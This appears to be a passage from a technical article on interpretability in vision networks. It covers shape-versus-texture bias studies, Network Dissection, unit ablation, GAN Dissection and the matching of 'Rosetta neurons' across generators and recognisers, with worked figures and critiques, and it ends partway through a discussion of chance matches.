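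*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for the 22-billion-parameter vision transformer that Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues describe in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023). Size alone does not explain such figures. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, a CLIP-like model with 8 billion parameters scored about 58%, below the 66% of a smaller model from the same family.

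Image generators have the highest shape bias figures. A generator can be used as a classifier by testing each category name as a caption and choosing the one that best accounts for the image. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports a shape bias of 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, compared with an average of 96% for people. These generators also learned from captions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of generating images from that of learning from text.

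A network can also contain information about shape that its classifications do not reflect. Hermann and colleagues froze AlexNet and trained linear classifiers on its internal responses to the cue-conflict images. The classifiers trained on its convolutional layers identified the shape category for 77.9% of images and the texture category for 65.6%, where chance was 6.25%. Yet AlexNet's own classifications mostly followed texture. Accuracy for shape fell in the later layers that turn features into labels, which suggests that much of the texture preference arises there. Two networks could therefore have the same shape and texture detectors but classify images differently because their last layers weight those detectors differently.

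### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the cue-conflict test favours texture in networks and shape in people. The texture pictures contain shapes, such as the outlines of chairs. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence across the image receives more evidence for the texture. The buttons people clicked showed silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

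A cue may win a conflict because it is more conspicuous, even if a network doesn't need it for ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each picture into tiles and shuffled them, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They weakened texture by smoothing fine detail while preserving strong edges, and removed colour by turning the pictures grey. Twenty people did the same task with written category names instead of icons.

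The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals:

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
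| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mainly on local shape, though modern training reduces this dependence. The results also vary with the subject matter. Networks trained on satellite images lost much more accuracy when images were smoothed, and those trained on medical images often lost more when colour was removed.

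The gap between 27.6% and 79.5% for the standard ResNet-50 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two alterations differ in strength. By the paper's measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Comparing the network with people avoids this problem, since both saw the same pictures. With smoothing, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so this network depends on fine texture much more than people do.

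The shuffling result counts against the idea that ResNet-50 works like a BagNet. The tiles of the 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so a network that only added up evidence from 33-pixel patches should lose little accuracy when the tiles move, apart from the effect of patches that cross the new seams. But the standard ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy.

The dispute is partly about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture of many bottles side by side counts as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues use the word for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail. The outline of a single bottle in that picture would remain after their smoothing, and they would call it local shape. Much of what Geirhos and colleagues call reliance on texture may therefore be what Burgert and colleagues call reliance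 on local shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both approaches. They point out that a network whose answers match the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. They also found that people often disagreed about which texture a cue-conflict image contained. Their replacement uses ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, presents each cue in as pure a form as possible, and scores how high the network ranks the correct label among all its labels. By this measure, texture accounts for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined sensitivity to the two cues, compared with a texture share of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

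The two tests also disagree about adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause errors. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that shape bias on cue-conflict images rose steadily with the strength of such training. Kim and colleagues found no significant change in preference with their own images, and count this in favour of their test because adversarial training is not meant to teach shape. But a method can have effects its designers did not intend, and whether this one increases reliance on shape is the point in dispute, so the argument is circular. The even split for ResNet-50 also depends on which twenty categories they chose and how recognisable they made each cue.

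## Network dissection: counting units that match named concepts

The OpenAI team took months to establish what ten curve detectors respond to, which is too slow for examining every unit in a network or comparing a dozen networks. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) examines each unit in less detail in order to cover many more. It measures how well each unit picks out each item on a long list of named concepts. A unit that does well enough for "lamp" counts as a lamp detector.

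### How a unit gets its label

The list comes from Broden, which merges five existing collections of labelled images into 1,197 concepts. It has 584 objects and 468 scenes but only 47 textures and 11 colours, along with some materials and object parts. Most labels apply to individual pixels, while texture and scene labels cover a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled cat, leg and black.

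For each unit, the method records the activation map for every image in Broden. It then finds the threshold T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions:

P(a > T) = 0.005.

Every unit has its own threshold, so a unit gains nothing from having large activations in general. Late layers have coarse maps. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer gives 14 × 14 values for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. The method enlarges the map to the size of the image by interpolation, so a point halfway between values of 2 and 4 gets a 3. The pixels above T form the unit's mask M, and the pixels with a given label form the concept's mask L. The score is their intersection over union (IoU):

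IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|.

The vertical bars denote the number of pixels, and the sums run over all images that have at least one label in the same category (such as colour or object) as the concept.

Suppose a unit's mask has 500 pixels in total, a concept's mask has 800, and they overlap by 50. The union has 500 + 800 − 50 = 1,250 pixels, so the score is 50/1,250 = 0.04. Bau and colleagues require a score above 0.04, so this unit narrowly fails to count as a detector. It would pass under the rule used for the project's online results, which is "at least 0.04".

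In the example, only 10% of the unit's mask lies on the concept, and the mask covers about 6% of the concept. This is a lenient standard for a detector, but it is well above chance, since a random mask covering 0.5% of the pixels would score below 0.005 on average for a concept of any size. The fixed threshold also limits the score for large concepts. If a concept filled 20% of the pixels, a unit whose whole mask lay on it would score only about 0.025.

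A unit that scores above the cut-off for several concepts is labelled with the highest-scoring one. The number of different labels in a layer is its number of unique detectors, so a layer with five dog units and one lamp unit has six detectors but two unique ones. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the counts but not the ranking of the networks.

The activation threshold matters more for individual labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes one unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses. With a much looser threshold, the best label for both is "brown".

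To check the labels, the researchers showed online workers 15 images for each unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. The researchers included only units for which people had already agreed on a description. In AlexNet's fifth layer, workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Some disagreements are about wording. For example, people described one unit as "horizontal lines", while the method labelled it "crosswalk".

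### How the mix changes with depth

Zhou and colleagues also sorted the units of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes by the kind of concept in people's descriptions. The table includes only units whose descriptions the workers confirmed:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
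| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |

Colours and textures account for 55 of the 57 described units in the first layer but only 35 of 194 in the fifth, where more than half match objects. Using automatic labels, Zhou and colleagues found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. The trend from simple to complex concepts therefore recurs across architectures, though growing receptive fields would make it more likely in any convolutional network.

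The automatic counts of texture units are less reliable than the counts of object units. In the fifth layer, workers accepted 39% of the method's texture labels, compared with 75% of its object labels. Broden has only 47 texture words, so a unit that detects an unlisted pattern may get the nearest listed word that passes the method's threshold.

### Comparing architectures and training data

In the last convolutional layer, ResNet-152 has the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give exact counts of object detectors for two of the five:

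| Network and training data | Units in the layer | Object detectors | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet, Places | 256 | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet-152, Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 |

ResNet-152 has eight times as many units as AlexNet, but when both are trained on Places, its units match only about twice as many different objects. Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that counting unique detectors may favour large networks. VGG-16 has the most unique detectors per unit. When the researchers widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, they found many more unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. The ranking of architectures therefore does not separate the effects of width and depth.

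Networks trained on Places develop more kinds of object detector than networks trained on ImageNet, even though the Places labels name no objects. Bau and colleagues suggest that a network can recognise a scene by the objects in it. The most common object detectors in the ImageNet networks are for dogs, which is unsurprising because many ImageNet classes are dog breeds. In the networks trained on Places, the most common are for water in AlexNet and for airplanes in ResNet-152.

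The influence of the training data also shows when a network moves from one dataset to the other. Zhou, Bau and colleagues continued training an ImageNet AlexNet on Places, and 139 of the 256 units in the fifth layer kept their concept. The other 117 changed, including one that went from white dogs to waterfalls. For all but 8 of them, the new concept looked somewhat like the old one, most often in shape or texture.

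Networks trained without labels have fewer named units in MIT's online results, which use the counts as page titles. In the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained for a long time on scene labels, 99 of 256 units match a named concept with an IoU of at least 0.04, and together they cover 61 concepts. An AlexNet that learned to predict the sounds that accompany video frames has 48 such units covering 21 concepts. Of two AlexNets that learned from the movement of a camera, one has 60 units covering 16 concepts and the other has 37 covering 13.

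Many units in the self-supervised networks share a texture label. At least eight units in the sound network are "banded", and at least ten in one of the camera networks are "lined". The sound network also has units for cars and heads, which are plausible sources of sound. A network that learned to colour grey pictures has almost no colour detectors. These differences fit Bau and colleagues' hypothesis that units come to represent what the training task requires. These self-supervised networks all date from 2017 or earlier, so the low counts may not apply to later methods such as SimCLR. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found many object detectors in a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to caption photographs, so language can take the place of class labels.

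Networks that differ only in their random starting weights have similar numbers of detectors and of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues take this to match Li and colleagues' results on convergent learning. The inference is weak, because two layers could each have 60 unique detectors with no concept in common.

### Rotating the units

Researchers had earlier claimed that single units are no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. If so, a layer might have a lamp unit only because lamps are easy to find in any direction of its response space. Bau and colleagues tested this claim on the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. They treated the 256 responses at each position as a vector r and multiplied it by a random rotation Q, so each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones, like units c and d in the earlier two-unit example.

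If g stands for the later layers, then

g(Qᵀ(Qr)) = g(r),

so a network that first undoes the rotation gives exactly the same answers. But the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations removed fewer, and the number fell steadily as the rotation increased. Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each on networks trained on Places and on ImageNet, and both lost many detectors.

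They also checked whether a network could learn to use the rotated responses without being given the inverse rotation. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the layers above from new random weights. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original responses and 51.7% with the rotated ones. Later layers can evidently use either set of responses, so accuracy alone is no reason to expect individual units to have a meaning.

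The test is good evidence that training aligns single units with concepts, at least in this layer, and that the basis is privileged. But it compares units with random directions, which are a rather poor alternative. A random direction in 256 dimensions has a cosine of only about 1/16 with any given unit, so it mixes a little of every unit. A well-chosen mixture of three or four units might match "lamp" better than any single unit does. The test also examines one network at a time, so it can't show whether two networks have the same axes.

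Rotation also showed a weakness of judging units by their top images. For "head", the best direction in the rotated layer had top images that looked as consistent as those of a real unit, but its overlap score over the whole dataset was lower.

### Whether the same label means the same feature

The project page of Bau and colleagues displays units with matching labels from three networks trained on Places. The highest scores shown for each concept are:

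| | House | Dog | Train | Plant | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.142 | 0.216 | 0.293 | 0.126 | 0.172 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.137 | 0.203 | 0.145 | 0.139 | 0.164 |
| VGG-16 | 0.070 | 0.205 | 0.126 | 0.086 | 0.150 |

All three dog units score about 0.2, but this doesn't show that they detect the same thing. Suppose dogs fill 300 pixels and two units each have a mask of 300 pixels, 100 of them on dogs. Both units score 100/500 = 0.2. One could respond to dogs' heads and the other to their legs, and their masks could have no pixels in common.

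The label on GoogLeNet's unit 759 is misleading. The project page lists the unit under "airplane" with a score of 0.144, but Bau and colleagues describe it in their paper as responding to white ellipsoids and jets. A unit in another network that responded only to jets would also be labeled an airplane detector, but the two units would respond differently to a picture of a white balloon.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined unit 150 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, an airplane unit with an overlap score of 0.09. Its peak activation separates ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else. That is impressive for a network trained only on scene labels. But if both accuracies are 85.6% and each class has 50 pictures,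 the unit flags about 86 of the 100 airplane pictures and about 7,200 of the 49,900 others. Other researchers found poor hit rates in units that network dissection had labelled as object detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

The method can also miss a feature that two networks share, because Broden's vocabulary may have no name for it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example. A unit for the legs of wooden stools may fail to match "chair" because its mask covers too little of the area with that label. High-low frequency detectors would probably get no label, or an unsuitable one, although they recur in several networks. The method also misses concepts that several units represent jointly, which would be common under superposition.

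### Removing units

If two lamp units have the same role, removing either one should harm the same abilities. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) that the units most selective for one class were no more important to a network's overall accuracy than other units, which suggested that studying selective units might be misleading.

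Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the result for overall accuracy but found large effects on single classes. Removing one bed-selective unit, by setting its weights to zero, lowered the overall accuracy of an AlexNet trained on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. For over half of the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 points. With 365 classes, the largest change will often be big by chance, but removing random directions did less harm to single classes than removing units.

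The same experiment is the most direct test of whether a label predicts a unit's role in another network. Zhou and colleagues trained five AlexNets from different starting weights. For each fifth-layer unit, they found the class whose accuracy fell most when the unit was removed. Using three of the networks, they fitted a classifier to predict this class from the unit's scores for all the concepts. The classifier was right for 38.67% of units in the other two networks, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes.

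Units with similar concept scores therefore often have similar roles in separately trained networks, but the prediction failed for about 61% of units. Some of these failures may be near misses. For example, a bed unit might matter most for youth hostels in one network and for bedrooms in another, which the measure would count as different roles. All five networks had the same architecture and training data, so agreement across architectures or tasks could well be lower.

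Bau, Zhu and colleagues removed groups of units from a VGG-16 trained on Places and measured how well it could still tell one scene from all others, where guessing gives 50%. The four most important units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Overall accuracy on the 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. With only those 20 units kept and the other 492 removed, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

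Across all 365 scenes, removing each scene's top 20 units reduced accuracy to 53.0% on average. Units important to many scenes also tended to match their concepts more closely. This supports the view that the classifier uses object units to recognize scenes. A unit's role also depends on the classes the network has to tell apart. An ImageNet classifier might have an equally good snow unit, but it has no ski resort class for the unit to help identify.

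### Naming units without a fixed list

The 2020 experiments replaced Broden's human annotations with a segmentation model, a network that labels every pixel of a new image. This let researchers label units on any set of images, including generated ones. The model's object labels overlap with human labels by only 23.4% on average, so a unit's score measures its agreement with an imperfect labeller. The 2020 paper also used a looser activation threshold of 1%, so its counts aren't comparable with those from 2017.

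Later methods do not need pixel labels. MILAN is trained on descriptions that people wrote for units, and it generates a phrase for the image regions that activate a new unit. CLIP-Dissect compares a unit's activations over a set of pictures with CLIP's scores for how well each phrase fits the same pictures, and chooses the phrase whose scores best match the activations. For example, a unit might have activations of 9, 8, 1 and 0 on four pictures. If CLIP gives high scores for "lamp" to the first two and for "bedroom" to the first and third, the unit gets the label "lamp".

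This approach needs only one number per unit and image, so it works as easily for the MLP units of a vision transformer as for convolutional channels. One could also apply network dissection to a transformer by enlarging the 14 × 14 grid of patch activations, but the overlap score would be harder to interpret because attention can carry information about a lamp to patches far from it.

An open vocabulary allows phrases that a fixed list of labels may lack, such as "the corner of a room", but the phrase chosen for a unit still depends on the pictures in the test set and on CLIP's errors. Scoring whole pictures also discards position. If most of the lamps in the test set stand on bedside tables, a lamp unit and a table unit will have similar activations and may get the same name, although pixel labels could distinguish them.

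## Rosetta neurons: units shared by image generators and recognisers

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) applied network dissection to generative adversarial networks (GANs) and found units for trees, doors, tables and sofas. Switching such units off often removed the objects from the images, and switching them on often made the objects appear. A classifier can use a tree unit to tell a park from a street, but an image generator has no labels to predict and could in principle produce trees without one.

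### Object units in a generator

The generators were Progressive GANs, each trained on one kind of scene, such as churches or living rooms. A generator turns 512 random numbers into increasingly large grids of activations, starting at 4 × 4 positions and ending with an image of 256 × 256 pixels. Its units have activation maps, as in a classifier, but the generator computes them before the image. A lamp unit in a generator therefore helps produce lamps rather than detecting them.

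To find out what a unit corresponds to, Bau and colleagues generated images, labelled the pixels with a segmentation model, and compared the labels with the unit's enlarged activation map. They scored the overlap (IoU) as for classifiers, but set the threshold differently, choosing for each unit and concept the one at which the unit's mask gives the most information about the concept.

One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with a score of 0.34, and one in a living-room generator matched sofas with a score of 0.29. The tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint, so the table unit does not represent one fixed pattern of pixels. Thirty-one of the 512 units in the table unit's layer matched tables or parts of tables, and 65 of the 512 in the sofa unit's layer matched sofas.

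Online workers then described the 512 units in one layer of the living-room generator without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on a word for 201 units, and the method gave 154 of these a confident label. Workers accepted 149 of the 154 labels. One of the units without a confident label responded to the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, which the segmentation model has no label for.

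The first layer of the living-room generator had almost no object units. Layers 4 to 7 had many units for objects and their parts, and from layer 10 onward most units matched materials, edges and colours. The later part of a generator thus resembles a classifier in reverse, because units for whole objects come before units for edges.

### Switching units off and on

An overlap score shows only that a unit is active where an object appears. To test whether units cause the object, Bau and colleagues forced a set of units to zero, or to a fixed high value, and measured the average causal effect:

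δ = (coverage with the units on − coverage with the units off) / ordinary coverage.

Coverage is the share of pixels that the segmentation model assigns to the object. If trees cover 10% of an image normally, 30% with the units on and 5% with them off, the effect is (0.30 − 0.05)/0.10 = 2.5.

Most objects depend on several units, and there are too many sets of 20 among 512 units to try them all. The researchers therefore gave each unit a number between 0 and 1 that set how strongly they forced it. They adjusted all the numbers together to increase the effect, with a penalty on large values.

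In a generator of conference rooms, removing 20 units erased most of the people, and removing other sets of 20 erased most of the curtains and windows. Tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser when their units were removed. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suspect that a generator learns to leave out only objects that are optional in its training images, and that chairs are not optional in conference rooms, nor windows in bedrooms.

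In a network that generates images of churches, forcing 20 door units on at one position at a time often produced a door of suitable size and style if the position was on a building. This worked most easily where there was already a window. In the sky or on a tree, it produced nothing. The door units therefore don't determine the result alone, since later layers can cancel their effect.

Bau and colleagues (2020) took a network that generates images of churches and removed the 20 units that best matched trees. The area covered by trees in 10,000 images fell by 53.3%. The images still looked realistic, and the generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Almost half of the tree area remained, so other units can also produce trees.

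Some units caused defects in the generated images. The researchers looked through the images that most strongly activated each unit in one layer and, in about ten minutes, identified 20 units associated with visible flaws. Removing them lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement probably depended on which units were removed.

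### Comparing a generator with a classifier by name

The 2020 paper also used the same segmentation model and threshold rule to examine a generator and a classifier. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, units matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of object part. In the layer with the most matches in a kitchen generator, 19 units matched objects and 41 matched parts of objects. Those 19 units probably cover fewer than 19 kinds of object, because many units in the layer matched the same concept, such as an oven or a chair.

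Part of this difference probably comes from training the classifier on 365 kinds of scene and the generator only on kitchens. The counts don't show whether an oven unit in the generator has a counterpart in the classifier. One window unit in the generator predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window, but it was inactive for some images with large windows. A window unit in a classifier might respond to just those windows.

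### Matching units by correlation

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, compared the units of generators and recognisers directly, without names. They named the matching units after the Rosetta Stone, which carries one text in three scripts. A generator can't take a photograph as input, so the images for the comparison come from the generator itself:

1. Generate 1,600 images from random inputs, and record the activation map of every unit in the generator for each image.
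2. Feed the images to a recogniser and record the maps of all its units, after the activation function.
3. For every pair of units, enlarge the smaller map to the size of the larger one and compute the correlation over all images and positions.
4. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches (K = 5).
5. Repeat this with other recognisers, and join the pairs that share a generator unit.
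6. Put generator units that match each other in the same way into one cluster, so that duplicates count as one concept.

The requirement in step 4 has to hold in both directions. Suppose two generator units, a and b, both respond to dog faces, and a recogniser has one unit for dog faces and one for grass:

| Correlation | Dog-face unit | Grass unit |
|---|---|---|
| Generator unit a | 0.8 | 0.1 |
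| Generator unit b | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If K were 1, only a and the dog-face unit would match. The closest match for b is also the dog-face unit, but that unit's closest match is a. The grass unit's closest match is b, but b correlates more with the dog-face unit. The rule removes pairs in which only one unit is the other's closest match. However, it sets no minimum correlation, so the pair with the highest correlation in a table always passes, even if that correlation is low.

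Step 5 joins units that match the same generator unit. If a generator unit matches one unit in each of five recognisers, all six form one Rosetta neuron. The method never compares the recognisers with each other, so it can't find a feature that all five share but the generator lacks.

The study used eight kinds of model:

| Model | Training task | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Predict labels | ImageNet |
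| DINO, ResNet-50 version | Self-supervised | ImageNet |
| DINO, vision transformer | Self-supervised | ImageNet |
| MAE, a vision transformer | Fill in hidden patches | ImageNet |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | Match images with text | Images with text from the web |
| BigGAN | Generate images | ImageNet |
| StyleGAN-XL | Generate images | ImageNet |
| StyleGAN2 | Generate images | Cats or horses |

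Around 50 concepts typically emerged for each dataset. For images of the tench, a fish, they included the fish and the head, hand and shirt of the person with it. They also included skin tone, as well as outlines and shading, which a list of object names would have missed.

Most of the models learned without labels, so shared labels can't explain these matches. Shared training photographs might explain them, since six of the eight models learned from ImageNet. CLIP did not, but even it was compared on images from a generator trained on one of the other datasets.

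### Using the matches to reconstruct photographs

If matched units represent the same thing, a recogniser's responses to a photograph should indicate how to set the generator to draw it. *Rosetta Neurons* tests this with inversion, the search for the input, normally random, that makes a generator reproduce a given image. The baseline adjusts the input to reduce perceptual loss, the difference between the generated image and the photograph in another network's features. The guided version also favours inputs that make each matched generator unit's activation map correlate with its recogniser partner's map for the photograph.

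The researchers ran both versions on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with StyleGAN-XL:

| Guidance | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual loss only | 13.99 | 0.340 | 0.48 |
| With DINO matches | 15.06 | 0.360 | 0.45 |
| With CLIP matches | 15.20 | 0.362 | 0.44 |
| With matches to all recognisers | 15.42 | 0.365 | 0.46 |

For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is −10 · log₁₀ of the mean squared pixel error. A score of 13.99 corresponds to a typical error of about 20% of the range from black to white, and 15.42 to about 17%, so the matches help, but the reconstructions remain rough. SSIM, which compares local structure, also improves most with all the matches. LPIPS, which measures how far apart two images are in a network's features, is best with CLIP alone.

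All three guided versions use genuine matches, so the table doesn't show how much arbitrary pairs of units would have helped. Some of the gain may come from any extra signal about the layout, since the researchers suggest that the matches help by guiding the early layers and constraining where things go.

A more convincing demonstration used a StyleGAN2 trained only on images of cats. Given a photograph of a dog and its matched units, the search found a cat in the same pose. The generator can't copy the dog's pixels, so the matched units must carry information about features both animals share, such as the nose, ears and outline.

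The researchers also removed objects from images, such as the beer from a glass. They lowered the values in the maps of one or two units, then searched for a new generator input that produced the altered maps. They did not overwrite the units directly, as *GAN Dissection* had done, because overwriting caused visible flaws in large generators. The new input changes activations throughout the network, so the edits show that the unit and the object vary together, but not that the unit alone causes the object.

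### Shared units in larger models

The 2023 method failed on diffusion models. The researchers suspected that the noisy image such a model receives at every step determines the result more than any single unit does. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) succeeded in matching units in diffusion models with a transformer architecture. This may have worked because their models produce an image in a single step, so there are no half-finished images to dominate the result.

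The comparisons used 50,000 generated images, spread evenly over the ImageNet classes, and covered only MLP units. Each unit could have at most one partner (K = 1). The recognisers came from three families: OpenCLIP, trained on images with text; DINOv2, which is self-supervised; and Pixio, trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Each comparison paired a generator and a recogniser of similar size. The models ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, or about 40,000 to 600,000 units.

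The number of matched pairs R grew with the average number of units N in the two models as a power law,

R = c · N^α,

with an exponent α between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has 10^0.6 ≈ 4 times as many shared units. The shared units are then 4/10, or 40%, of their former proportion.

The largest models in the study have 15 times as many units as the smallest, so with α = 0.6 the proportion of shared units falls to about 34% of its value in the smallest models. With α = 0.7 it falls to about 44%. Whatever the constant c is, more than half of the units in the largest models would have no partner, even if every unit in the smallest models had one.

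The pattern held under several changes of method. Allowing more than one partner raised the number of pairs but left the exponent in a similar range. Counting only generator units with a partner in two recognisers, such as OpenCLIP and Pixio, also left the exponent in a similar range. Language models with up to 30 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range.

The power laws explain about 99% of the variance, but the fit is less secure than that figure suggests. The curves for OpenCLIP and Pixio have five sizes each and the curve for DINOv2 has only three, and a line with two free parameters will often fit three points well. The generators at the three smaller sizes come from one family and the two larger ones come from two others, so other aspects of the design change along with size.

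DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, did not follow the law, and its number of matches did not rise steadily with model size. Dravid and colleagues note that DINOv3's training pushes intermediate layers to keep statistics from earlier in training, and suspect this changes how features are divided among units. If they are right, the growth of shared units depends on training method as well as model size.

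### A capacity model of the power law

To explain the exponent, Dravid and colleagues treat a network as a fixed budget of units over which many features compete. They rank the features by importance and assume that importance falls as a power of the rank r:

w_r = C · r^(−β), with β > 1.

The model also assumes that there are always more features than units, so the network must store many of them in superposition. The isolation score s_r measures how cleanly any single unit represents feature r. It is the variance the feature causes in its best unit, divided by the variance from everything else in that unit. If the feature causes 75% of that unit's variance, s_r is 3.

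Making a feature cleaner has diminishing returns. If the activations are Gaussian, reading the unit reduces the uncertainty about the feature, measured as variance, from 1 to 1/(1 + s_r). The benefit is then proportional to log(1 + s_r). Raising s_r from 0 to 1 gains 0.69, while raising it from 10 to 11 gains only 0.09. The total variance of the units grows in proportion to their number N, which limits the sum of all the scores. The network's problem is therefore to

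maximise Σ w_r · log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant.

At the best allocation, a little more budget must bring the same benefit wherever it goes. If it brought more for one feature than for another, moving some budget to that feature would improve the total. The benefit of a small increase in s_r is w_r/(1 + s_r), so this quantity has the same value λ for every feature that receives any budget:

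C · r^(−β) / (1 + s_r) = λ.

Let r₀ be the rank at which s_r reaches 0. Setting s_r = 0 there gives λ = C · r₀^(−β), and substituting this back gives

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r up to r₀, and s_r = 0 beyond it.

The remaining unknown is r₀, which follows from the budget. Treating the ranks as continuous and adding up the scores from 1 to r₀ gives

κN = (r₀^β − β·r₀)/(β − 1) + 1.

In a large network, r₀^β outweighs the other terms because β is greater than 1. So r₀^β grows in proportion to N, and r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β).

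A feature counts as shared if its score is at least a threshold τ. Solving (r₀/r)^β − 1 = τ for r shows that the shared features are those up to rank r₀ · (1 + τ)^(−1/β). Their number is a fixed fraction of r₀, so it also grows as N^(1/β).

The threshold makes sense because units in two networks can correlate strongly only if each isolates the shared feature well. If the feature has a score of s in both units, and their other contents are unrelated, the correlation between the units is s/(1 + s). A score of 3 gives 0.75, and a score of 1 gives 0.5.

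The formulas are simplest for β = 2 and κ = 1, where the budget equation becomes N = (r₀ − 1)². With τ = 3, a network with 10,000 units has r₀ = 101 and about 50 shared features. With 1,000,000 units, r₀ is 1,001 and there are about 500. A hundredfold increase in units gives ten times as many shared features, while their proportion of all units falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. The features also become cleaner, since the score of the tenth most important one rises from about 100 to about 10,000.

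The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β values from 2 down to about 1.4. Nobody has measured β separately, and any exponent between 0 and 1 would fit some value of it, so the power law is weak evidence for the model. Dravid and colleagues also simulated pairs of networks and recovered the predicted exponents to within about 0.05. But they built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated units, so the simulation tests whether the matching procedure finds isolated features, not whether trained networks allocate their units as the model predicts.

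The assumption that both networks rank features in the same order of importance also holds less well for a generator and a recogniser than for two similar models. For example, the exact shade of a wall may matter a lot for drawing a room but very little for identifying the room.

### Controls and a test of selectivity

The matching rule could in principle produce many pairs by chance. Suppose two networks have N units each and the correlations between them are independent random numbers. A pair passes with K = 1 if its correlation is the highest of the 2N − 1 entries in its row and column, which happens with probability 1/(2N − 1). With N² possible pairs, about N/2 would pass.

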